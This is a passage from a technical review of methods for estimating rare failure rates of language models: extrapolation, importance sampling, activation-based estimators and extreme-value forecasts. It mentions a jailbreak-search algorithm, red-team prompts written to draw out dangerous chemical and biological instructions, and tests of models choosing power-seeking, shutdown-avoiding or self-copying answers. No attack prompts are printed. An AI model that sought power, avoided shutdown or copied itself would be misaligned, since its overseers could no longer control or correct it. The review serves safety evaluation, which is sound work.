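d² log P(α)/dα² = Var(G | failure) − E[V | failure]

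V is the sum, over the positions in an answer, of the variance of d under the blend's next-token probabilities. The two terms bend the curve in opposite directions. Differences between failures flatten it towards the target, so a straight line from the anchor comes out too low, while saturation steepens it, so the line comes out too high.

Suppose again that an agent can lose data by deleting a file or by overwriting it. In the target model, deletions happen in one run in a million and overwrites in four runs in a million. Each unit of α multiplies the deletion rate by 10 but leaves the overwrite rate unchanged. Four units above the target, the agent deletes files in 1% of runs, and a batch of 1,024 runs will almost certainly contain no overwrites. Extending the line back to the target model therefore gives an estimate of one failure in a million runs, a fifth of the true rate of five in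 a million.

This can happen even when the fit near the anchor is good. In *Extrapolation Method for System Reliability Assessment*, Qin, Nishijima and Faber (2012) give an engineering example with a true failure probability of one in two million. Points with probabilities between about 2% and 0.1% fall on a straight line when plotted on axes scaled for the chosen formula, but points with lower probabilities depart from that line, so the extrapolation fails. They conclude that such a formula needs a sound mathematical basis, because a flexible enough curve can fit any set of points without predicting the next one.

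ALE can estimate the curvature at the anchor but not along the rest of the path, and it doesn't correct for curvature. Over the 5.5 units in the token-comparison example, a constant curvature of only 0.1 would make the estimate wrong by a factor of 4.5.

### Extrapolating or reweighting

The anchor batch can also provide an importance sampling estimate, with the blend as the proposal model. This estimate doesn't rely on a straight-line fit, but it can miss kinds of failure that the blend rarely produces. ALE reports the extrapolated estimate and uses the importance sampling estimate as a check.

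Reichherzer and colleagues also tested importance sampling from a blend chosen with a labelled pilot. They chose the blend using the cross-entropy criterion from Angell and colleagues, but did not use the activation steering from that work. In the table, an error of 1 means a perfect match with the direct count, and the spread is the factor by which the ratios of estimate to count typically scatter.

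| Method | Short expressions: median error | Spread | Labels | Whole functions: median error | Spread | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, extrapolated | 1.36 | 1.78 | 14,300 | 1.39 | 2.36 | 7,200 |
| ALE's batch, reweighted | 1.35 | 1.55 | 14,300 | 1.30 | 6.25 | 7,200 |
| Reweighted, blend chosen with labels | 1.19 | 1.32 | 56,100 | 1.42 | 4.10 | 20,700 |

On short expressions, where each failure takes a single form, using labels to choose the blend gave the most accurate results but needed about four times as many labels as ALE. The two methods generated similar amounts of text, because ALE also drew about 36,000 unlabelled answers. ALE therefore helps most when labels are harder to get than generated text.

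Whole functions can fail in several ways, and both kinds of reweighting sometimes gave estimates far from the direct count. The next table gives some of the estimates as ratios to the direct count. Coverage is the share of the target's observed failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures.

| Failure and checkpoint | Direct rate | Extrapolated ÷ direct | Reweighted ÷ direct | Coverage |
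|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption setup, later | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| YAML file loading, step 8 | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| YAML file loading, step 9 | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Login token errors, later | 0.11% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 61% |
| Encryption setup, earlier | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Search pattern input, later | 0.019% | 1.88 | 1.08 | 97% |

Reweighting was more accurate when coverage was high, and extrapolation when it was low. A tester can't use this to choose between them, because calculating coverage requires the target's own failures.

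The YAML rows show that safety training can change the kind of failure as well as the rate. The training taught the model to use a safe loading function. In the direct counts at steps 8 and 9, every failing answer used the safe function but didn't handle the error that a malicious file caused. These answers failed the security test without demonstrating the vulnerability it was meant to detect. At step 9, the extrapolated estimate was about an eighth of the direct count.

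The estimate for the later encryption checkpoint was accurate partly by luck. Its anchor had a failure rate of 30%, and the slope there was about 4.8 per unit of α. The direct counts imply an average slope of 7.6 between the anchor and the earlier checkpoint, and 3.5 between the earlier and later checkpoints. The line was therefore too shallow up to the earlier checkpoint, which made the estimate there five times too high. It was too steep after that, which nearly cancelled the error by the later checkpoint.

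The best place to sample also differs between the methods. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved the anchor up by one unit of α on 35 short-expression targets, only 6 extrapolated estimates stayed within a factor of three. The reweighted estimates all stayed within that range even when the anchor moved up two units. At three units, one reweighted estimate was 283 times too low because the batch no longer contained the answer that had accounted for 99% of the estimate.

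If the two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because they can miss the same failures. In the data-loss example, reweighting a batch without overwrites would also give one failure in a million and miss the same four fifths of the failures as the extrapolated estimate.

ALE needs the full token probabilities of two versions that share a vocabulary, which developers have but outside testers of closed models usually don't. The published tests cover only short pieces of code written by Qwen3-8B on fixed prompts. In longer answers, amplification can change many things unrelated to the failure, which makes the divergence a less reliable guide to where to put the anchor.

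## Searching for rare inputs that cause a failure

The methods so far mostly keep the prompt fixed and look for rare answers. Under greedy decoding, every query risk is 0 or 1, so the average failure rate is the share of inputs on which the model fails. The hard part is finding those inputs. Model B in the painkiller example fails this way, on every prompt that gives a child's weight in pounds.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simple version of the problem. They estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token is a particular rare token, given a known distribution of inputs. They studied these rare events because they can become much more common after release if the inputs change, for example when an attacker searches for weak points.

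### A test with one-token failures

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, random English words, and Python tokens ending in a colon. In all eight, the token at each position is drawn independently, so an input's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

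To get reference values, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution. They then randomly picked 256 target tokens from those the model chose at rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times per target. If a target's true probability is one in 10 million, more than 99% of sets of 65,536 random inputs would never produce it.

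### Changing the inputs

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, but they alter the input distribution instead of the model. Both raise the target token's logit, its score before the softmax.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each input token separately. It uses gradients, which estimate how much the target's logit would change if a different token stood at a given position. The new probability of token u at position i is

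q_i(u) ∝ p_i(u) × e^(s_i(u)/T)

where p_i(u) is the original probability, s_i(u) is the token's average estimated effect on the target's logit, and T sets how far the method departs from the original distribution. Suppose 16 characters are equally likely at some position, and "f" raises the target's logit by 2 while the others have no effect. With T = 1, the method draws "f" 33% of the time instead of 6.25%. It then gives each input containing "f" a lower weight to compensate.

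ITGIS can't represent combinations. If the target's logit is high only when the last two tokens match, no single token is responsible, and raising tokens one at a time achieves little. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores whole inputs:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(M_t(x)/T)

where M_t(x) is the target's logit on input x. This has the same form as the tilted distribution that Dorman and colleagues used for answers, and MHIS also samples from it with a Markov chain. At each step, the method picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

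Any method of finding failing inputs can become an importance sampler, as long as the tester can calculate the importance weights. But estimating the failure rate is more demanding than attacking the model, because it requires inputs that represent all the ways the failure can happen, not just one input that works.

### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate of zero if the search finds no failing input. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, explores strategies that don't depend on finding one. Wu and Hilton's other two methods, which they call activation extrapolation, run the model on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activations or logits, and calculate how often the rare output would occur under that distribution.

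Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the simpler of the two. For each input, it records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit. It then fits a Gaussian to these differences and calculates the probability that the difference reaches zero.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the tail. If the target is on average five standard deviations behind, a Gaussian gives a probability of one in 3.5 million. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, gives one in 1,500 for the same mean and standard deviation. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, recalled that the team's early attempts to model logits as Gaussian failed because the bulk of the distribution did not predict its tails.

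Those attempts led to Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which makes a weaker assumption. It splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent.

1. The method runs the model on n inputs and records the last activation before the model computes its logits.
2. It "whitens" these activations, changing their coordinates so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. It finds the shortest vector in the whitened space that makes the target token win.
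4. It splits every activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. It combines every a with every b, and reports the share of the n² combinations in which the target wins.

Suppose the model outputs the target only when a and b are both in their most favourable 1 in 10,000. If a and b are independent, the probability is one in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs would contain six or seven favourable values of each, but almost certainly no input with both. QLD would pair every sampled a with every sampled b, and about 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations would produce the target, which matches the true probability.

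For a given b, the winning values of a form a single interval, so the method can sort the values of a once and look up how many fall inside, instead of checking billions of combinations one by one.

The direction matters because both parts should contribute about equally. If *a* alone had to reach a one-in-100-million value, no observed *a* would be large enough and recombining would not help. Whitening removes correlation but not every kind of dependence, so the independence assumption can also fail. In the example, if no input made both parts favourable at once, the true probability would be zero, but QLD would still estimate one in 100 million.

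### How the four methods ranked

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss depends only on the ratio of the estimated probability to the true one, so a tenfold error counts the same at one in a billion as at one in 100,000. With squared error, mistakes on the rarest tokens would add almost nothing to the loss. The loss also penalises underestimates more than overestimates and is infinite for an estimate of zero.

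Several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b before scoring the methods. They chose a, b and c separately for each method and distribution to minimise the loss against the reference values, and scored each token using values fitted to the other 255 tokens.

After this adjustment, both importance samplers did better on average than QLD, which did better than GLD. ITGIS did better than MHIS on the smaller models and worse on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The best method also varied between distributions. For example, MHIS did best on hexadecimal characters and ITGIS on Spanish text.

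All four methods beat direct sampling, though GLD only barely. Direct sampling was easy to beat. Its samples were nearly all zeros, so after the adjustment it amounted to guessing the same probability for all 256 tokens. Wu's *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025) calls the baselines that QLD beat "quite weak".

### Training a model to lower the estimate

Wu and Hilton still value activation extrapolation because it can give a positive estimate without an example of a failing input. This could also matter when a developer trains a model to lower its estimated failure rate. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which finds failing inputs and trains the model on them, so it can only address failures that the search finds. Training to lower an activation-based estimate could discourage a dangerous combination of activations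 before anyone knew which input would produce it.

Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to a model's activations that cause bad outputs, and trains the model to resist them. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that this method doesn't rely on finding failing inputs either.

The only evidence that training on such estimates works comes from very small networks. Wu used an estimate of accuracy calculated from the network's structure to train such networks to find the second-largest number in a list. These networks were often more accurate than those trained with the standard loss, although some sampling-based training methods did even better.

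In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's expected output without running it on any inputs. They studied multilayer perceptrons (simple networks of fully connected layers) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. Their method starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. It also tracks higher-order cumulants, which describe departures from a Gaussian distribution.

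The method's advantage over direct sampling grew as events became rarer. With about as much computation as N direct samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities of 0.01/N with a relative error below 30%. If N were a million, that probability would be one in 100 million.

These methods don't yet work on trained networks. Training can make particular higher-order terms important, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that an estimator would need extra information about which terms to track. When the team used such estimates to train one small network to imitate another, the training worked but did no better than the ordinary method.

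### Splitting among activations

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) combines activation extrapolation with splitting. Its method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), copies promising activations instead of partial answers.

1. The method records the final-layer activations from 65,536 ordinary inputs and whitens them.
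2. It models each coordinate as an independent Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom.
3. It takes 2,000 of the activations and scores each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
4. It sets a threshold at the 60th percentile of the scores, discards the activations below it, and copies the rest until there are 2,000 again.
5. It moves each copy through 900 steps of a Markov chain. The steps favour activations that are typical under the model from step 2, and the method rejects any step that falls below the threshold.
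6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 with rising thresholds until the target wins, then multiplies together the shares that passed each threshold.

About 40% of samples pass each round, so an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. Moving the copies restores some of the variety that splitting tends to lose.

Even if every step works perfectly, the method estimates the target's probability under the fitted distribution, not under the real inputs. Some activations that the chain reaches may not correspond to any text. The estimate also depends heavily on the fitted tail. When Parulekar and Liu tested 12 target tokens on hexadecimal inputs, the standard setting gave one estimate that was at least 1,000 times too low, while a Gaussian gave 11.

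### Scoring without the true answers

Parulekar and Liu object to the adjustment in the earlier comparison because it uses the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. The adjustment can also hide large errors. For example, it would perfectly correct estimates that were always exactly 100 times too high. The earlier ranking therefore shows how much information each method's estimates contain, not how accurate they are.

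To score unadjusted estimates, including zeros, they propose the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss:

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes them about equally, and at α = 2 it is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from ε. The table gives the penalties for a true probability of one in 10 million, using the values of ε from the main comparison.

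| Estimate | Penalty at α = 1.5 | Penalty at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 100 times too high | 16 | 3.6 |
| 100 times too low | 16 | 94 |
| Zero | about 330 | about 300,000 |

Parulekar and Liu then repeated the benchmark with ITGIS, MHIS, QLD and GA-AMLS, leaving out GLD. The next table shows the losses averaged over the eight distributions.

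| Method | α = 1.5: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | α = 2: 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,020 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,550 |

QLD now beats both importance samplers, the reverse of the original result. The importance samplers often found no failing input, and the penalty for an estimate of zero dominates their scores. The size of their disadvantage therefore depends partly on the choice of ε, which sets that penalty. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved QLD's estimates.

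The two rankings are compatible because the importance samplers' estimates are more informative after a correction based on known answers, while QLD's are more usable without one. A tester could try to learn a correction from common tokens, whose probabilities direct sampling can measure, but that correction might not hold for rare tokens.

### Errors that remain large

GA-AMLS did best at α = 1.5, though it only narrowly beat QLD on the two-layer model because it did poorly on hexadecimal inputs. It outperformed QLD mainly on the rarest tokens. On the two- and four-layer models, QLD was more accurate for tokens more common than about one in two million.

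Even the best average loss at α = 1.5, which was 17, equals the loss a method would get if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. A few very bad estimates can raise an average, so many individual errors were probably smaller. But a tester would have trouble telling which estimates were bad, because agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence of accuracy. When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS five times on the same token, the results usually agreed closely, even though the error varied greatly from one token to another.

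At α = 2, QLD had the lowest losses, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to its tendency to overestimate. They suggest that this bias may suit an audit for catastrophic risks, where missing a failure is worse than a false alarm. But the bias doesn't reliably prevent missed failures. At α = 2, even an estimate a million times too high has a loss of only about 13, so QLD's average losses of 857 and 2,020 must include some severe underestimates.

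GA-AMLS also takes far more computation than the other methods. On the two-layer model, one estimate took 408 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. Based on the published operation counts, at least seven million direct samples could be drawn with the same computation. A sample of that size would contain a one-in-100,000 token about 70 times and would also provide estimates for every other token. Estimating all 256 targets with GA-AMLS would take nearly half as much computation as the 4.3 billion direct samples behind the reference values. The method therefore makes most sense when a tester needs estimates for only a few very rare events.

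### From one token to real failures

A developer worried about a single token could block it, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge. The failures that matter usually involve many tokens, and often tool calls. Some of them could fit into the same framework if a judge model defined what counts as a failure. For example, a failure could be any input for which GPT-4 classifies the code that the model wrote as containing a bug. The judge's output is then one word, but the estimate has to account for everything the model writes and for how the judge responds to it. The estimate also inherits the judge's errors. QLD and GA-AMLS use only the activation behind one token, which does not determine a long answer.

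The largest model in these tests had four layers, so the results may not hold for models in public use. Hilton called the goal of handling long outputs and outside tools "scarily ambitious", which is one reason the team went back to simpler networks.

Real prompts are also harder to describe than the test inputs because their words depend on each other. The importance samplers need the probability of each input to compute its weight, and nobody knows the probability that a user will send a particular message. A developer could generate test prompts with a language model and calculate their probabilities, but the estimate would then apply to that model's prompts instead of real users' prompts. GLD and QLD need only a sample of inputs, so they could run on logged conversations.

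## Forecasting from a test set to deployment scale

A developer who has measured the query risk of 1,000 prompts may want to know the highest query risk among the next 100,000. The search methods above try to find such high-risk prompts. Jones and colleagues instead use the riskiest test prompts to predict this maximum, assuming that later prompts come from the same distribution.

Query risks are useful here because they vary even when a test produces no failures. A failure count of zero can't be extrapolated, but the query risks might still range from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The spacing of the highest risks gives some indication of how high the risks of later queries will be.

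### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory does for the largest value in a sample what the central limit theorem does for the average. Its main result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, applies when the distribution of the maximum settles into a fixed shape as the sample grows, after suitable shifting and rescaling. Only three shapes are possible:

- **Fréchet**, for heavy tails such as the Pareto distribution's, in which very large values are fairly common.
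- **Gumbel**, for lighter tails such as those of the exponential, Gaussian and lognormal distributions.
- **Weibull**, for tails that end at a finite limit, such as the uniform distribution's.

A related result describes all the values above a high threshold. As Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, sets out, the probability that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than y approaches

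(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. The shape is positive for Fréchet tails and negative for Weibull tails. For Gumbel tails it is zero, and the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The logarithm of that expression is a straight line in y, which is what makes extrapolation easy.

### The Gumbel-tail method

A straight line drawn through query risks themselves would soon pass 100%. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each query risk p into a score with no upper or lower limit, using natural logarithms:

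ψ = −log(−log p)

A query risk of one in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, a risk of 50% has a score of 0.37, and a risk of 99% has a score of 4.6.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes a Gumbel tail, so that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. To find a and b, it takes the ten highest test scores and fits a line by least squares. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as a value that about one prompt in 1,000 exceeds, the second highest as one that two in 1,000 exceed, and so on.

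The forecast comes from solving the line for the score Q(n) that one prompt in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so log S is −log n, and

−log n = aQ(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in the last formula, but this does not follow from the line before it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct version in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

Converting the score back into a query risk pₙ gives

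−log pₙ = e^(−Q(n)) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Since a is negative, −log pₙ falls as a power of n. The method extends this power law from the test set to deployment.

The theorem alone does not determine which of the three shapes applies. Jones and colleagues expect a Gumbel tail by analogy with training, where a model's average loss on text falls roughly as a power of the computation used. They compare drawing more prompts to using more computation to find a bad one. The analogy makes the formula plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

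### A worked example

Suppose that one test prompt in 100 has a query risk p of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has a query risk of at least 10⁻³. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 then lowers −log p from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by 0.75 again.

| Number of prompts | −log p | Query risk that one prompt in this many exceeds |
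|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5% |

Here a is about −8.0 and b about −22.4. The formula with the wrong sign would give 98% at 10,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues use the last column to forecast worst-query risk, but it is not an upper bound. Even if the line is exactly right, the riskiest of n prompts exceeds the one-in-n value 63% of the time. A developer who wants an upper bound that holds 95% of the time for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should use the value for about two million prompts, which is 7%, instead of the value for 100,000, which is 2%.

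The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose query risk is above some threshold. In the example, about one prompt in 26,000 has a query risk above 1%. The other is the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure among the future prompts. The method estimates this by simulation, drawing a query risk for each future prompt from the measured values for the bulk of the distribution and from the line for the tail, then calculating the chance from those draws.

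Aggregate risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. In the example, the 1,000 riskiest of the 100,000 prompts would produce about 0.5 failures on average if the model answered each once. The aggregate risk would be about 40% even if the other 99,000 prompts never caused a failure.

### Tests on questions about dangerous substances

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to comply with any request wrote 100,000 prompts intended to draw out the answer. The team discarded prompts that already contained the key information, because an attacker would not know it.

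The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For most forecasts, a failure meant that the model produced one fixed sentence of instructions, and for forecasts of behaviour frequency, it meant that the model produced a telltale keyword in that sentence. The team could calculate the probability of either output directly, without sampling answers. They made forecasts from small sets of prompts and compared them with results from much larger sets.

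A log-normal baseline fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Test prompts | Deployment prompts | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 100 to 1,000 | the full set | 0.8 | 3.7 |
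| Aggregate risk | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better on all three, but an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Some of those misses would not matter in practice, because the risks were negligible either way (the paper's plot goes down to 10⁻⁴⁰).

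The average error in forecasts of worst-query risk fell from 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. A perfect estimate of the one-in-n query risk would fall below the actual maximum 63% of the time, so the 34% rate also means that the method tends to forecast too high.

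### Forecasts from sampled answers

Checking for a fixed sentence misses paraphrases, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each prompt, or 500 if failures were very rare, and counted the share that contained the keyword anywhere. They left out questions for which some prompt in an initial sample produced the keyword at least half the time.

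The forecasts of worst-query risk for up to 10,000 prompts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst risk in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of three. When the worst-query risk rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in the larger set, the method predicted this three times out of four.

These errors are much smaller than those for fixed sentences, partly because the risks themselves were larger. Sampling also adds an error that this comparison can't detect, because Jones and colleagues measured the risks in the larger set by sampling too. A forecast could match those measurements and still be wrong about the true risks. For example, if each of 10,000 prompts had a query risk of exactly 0.1%, then with 100 answers per prompt the highest observed share would probably be 3%, which is 30 times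 too high.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves more generally that testing with n answers per prompt, even on an unlimited number of prompts, determines only the first n moments of the distribution of query risk p. These moments are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ. With one answer per prompt, a tester learns only the average failure rate and can't tell Model A from Model B in the painkiller example. A forecast of what happens when users try each prompt more than n times therefore depends partly on an assumed shape for the distribution.

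### Forecasts of misaligned actions

Another set of experiments covered ordinary use instead of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Given each system prompt, the target model, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, a government agency lets the model either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies, and choosing to create new policies counts as power-seeking.

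The query risk was the probability of the misaligned answer, and the forecasts estimated the highest probability that any of 10,000 to 90,000 system prompts would produce. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal baseline. Many of these cases were easy because at least one test prompt already made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In the other cases, the average error was 14 points for the Gumbel-tail method and 18 for the log-normal baseline. When Jones and colleagues combined the answers to ten questions into one score, the two methods did about equally well.

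The team also used the forecasts to choose whether a cheap model or an expensive one should write attack prompts on a fixed budget. The choice based on the forecasts was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the options' actual risks differed by a factor of more than 100, it was right 79% of the time.

Language models wrote all of these prompts from a few templates, and real users' prompts are probably more varied. None of the simulated attackers changed tactics in response to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest building test sets from past traffic or a small beta test, and updating the forecast as real prompts come in.

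### Errors from fitting ten scores

Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that a forecast based on ten scores is sensitive to which prompts are in the test set. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced the error for behaviour frequency from 0.80 to 0.38 orders of magnitude, but a developer normally has only one test set. The method also provides no uncertainty interval, which the paper leaves to future work.

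Schwarzer and Niekum calculated how large this error is when the tail is perfectly straight. With ten scores and a hundredfold increase in the number of prompts, the average forecast equals the highest score expected among 4.6 times as many prompts as intended. In the worked example, this would make the forecast for 100,000 prompts about 5% instead of 2%.

Part of this bias comes from how the method ranks the test scores. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 value, but on a logarithmic scale that score is on average closer to one in 1,800. This tilts the fitted line too far toward higher risk. Fitting the rarity to the score, instead of the score to the rarity, tilts it further. Jones and colleagues saw the same pattern, with overestimates that grew with the length of the forecast.

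Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias, but random error remains. For forecasts from 44 prompts to 891, the typical error after correction is equivalent to misjudging the number of prompts by a factor of about 14. Part of this error comes from chance in which prompts appear later. Even the best possible forecast of this type from ten scores would have a typical error equivalent to a factor of about ten.

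### When the tail is not straight

The line also has to stay straight far beyond the range of the test scores. A tail of the Gumbel type doesn't guarantee this, because the theorem describes a limit that real samples may be far from. A Gaussian is of the Gumbel type, for example, but its log survival curve keeps bending downwards, so extending a straight line through its top scores gives forecasts that are too high.

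Small differences in the tail's shape ξ matter more as the forecast gets longer. In the next table, the query risk and slope at the one-in-1,000 prompt are the same as in the worked example, and only ξ beyond that point changes.

| Shape ξ | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts | 1 million prompts | 1 billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 7% |
| 0 (Gumbel) | 0.6% | 2% | 5% | 29% |
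| 0.1 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 14% | 85% |

At 10,000 prompts the three forecasts are nearly the same, but at a billion they range from 7% to 85%. The experiments covered increases of at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is an increase of six. Jones and colleagues reply that measuring query risks for billions of prompts is infeasible, and that reaching that scale takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. The extra distance on the plot is modest, but the forecasts in the table diverge widely over it.

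A developer can't settle the question by estimating ξ from a typical test. According to Zhou, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two tails takes about 1,570 scores above the threshold from each. In a pilot with 100 such scores per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change ξ by 0.28, and the formula passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 15 times as much data, the difference was 0.009.

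Zhou's full results give the Gumbel assumption (ξ = 0) some indirect support. For toxicity scores from four open models, converted to log-odds, the estimates of ξ ranged from about 0 to −0.18. For two of the models, the confidence interval lay entirely below zero, and a straight-line forecast would be too high if ξ is negative. The scores were a classifier's ratings of single answers, so these results may not carry over to query risks.

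### Prompts missing from the test

A forecast can be far too low if the riskiest prompts are of a kind that the test happened to miss. In the painkiller example, one message in 1,000 gives a child's weight in pounds. A test of 100 messages would include no such message 90% of the time, and the scores of the other messages would not reveal the risk. About 100 of the next 100,000 messages would be of this kind. The forecast fails here even though both sets of messages come from the same distribution, which is the method's main assumption. A change in the kinds of prompts that users send would add more error.

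Schwarzer and Niekum also found that forecasts were too low on real prompts. They used 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the median forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. Each model's largest shortfall was between a factor of 5 and 246, with no clear trend as models got larger.

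Those tests were smaller than the ones Jones and colleagues used, and the factors are for the test size that gave each model's worst forecast. On other measures, such as the length or toxicity of replies in WildChat, the forecasts were mostly too high. For a similar offensive-word score on Qwen3-0.6B, the average forecast for ten times as many prompts was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

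Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it so that a line through its highest test scores predicts its highest deployment scores. In a game where prompts are meant to extract a password, the fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version cut the error on toxic WildChat prompts by a factor of 3.2.

Training a model to be predictable can make its replies worse. In the first runs on WildChat, the forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. The training had penalised changes to the model's behaviour at the wrong token, so it did not prevent this. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

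### Forecasts from estimated query risks

Jones and colleagues relied mainly on fixed sentences because sampling enough answers to every prompt takes too much computation. They suggested importance sampling as an alternative that needs less computation. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on 309 harmful requests, each of which Grok-3 had reworded 25 times. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and 70% to a deployment set.

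Their forecast is the probability that the riskiest of n new prompts has a query risk above a threshold τ:

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a query risk of τ or less. If 1% of test prompts are above the threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts is above it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues report that these forecasts closely matched the results for the deployment set at different thresholds.

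This task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and the formula doesn't extrapolate beyond the risks already observed. If no test prompt is above the threshold, the forecast is zero for any number of new prompts.

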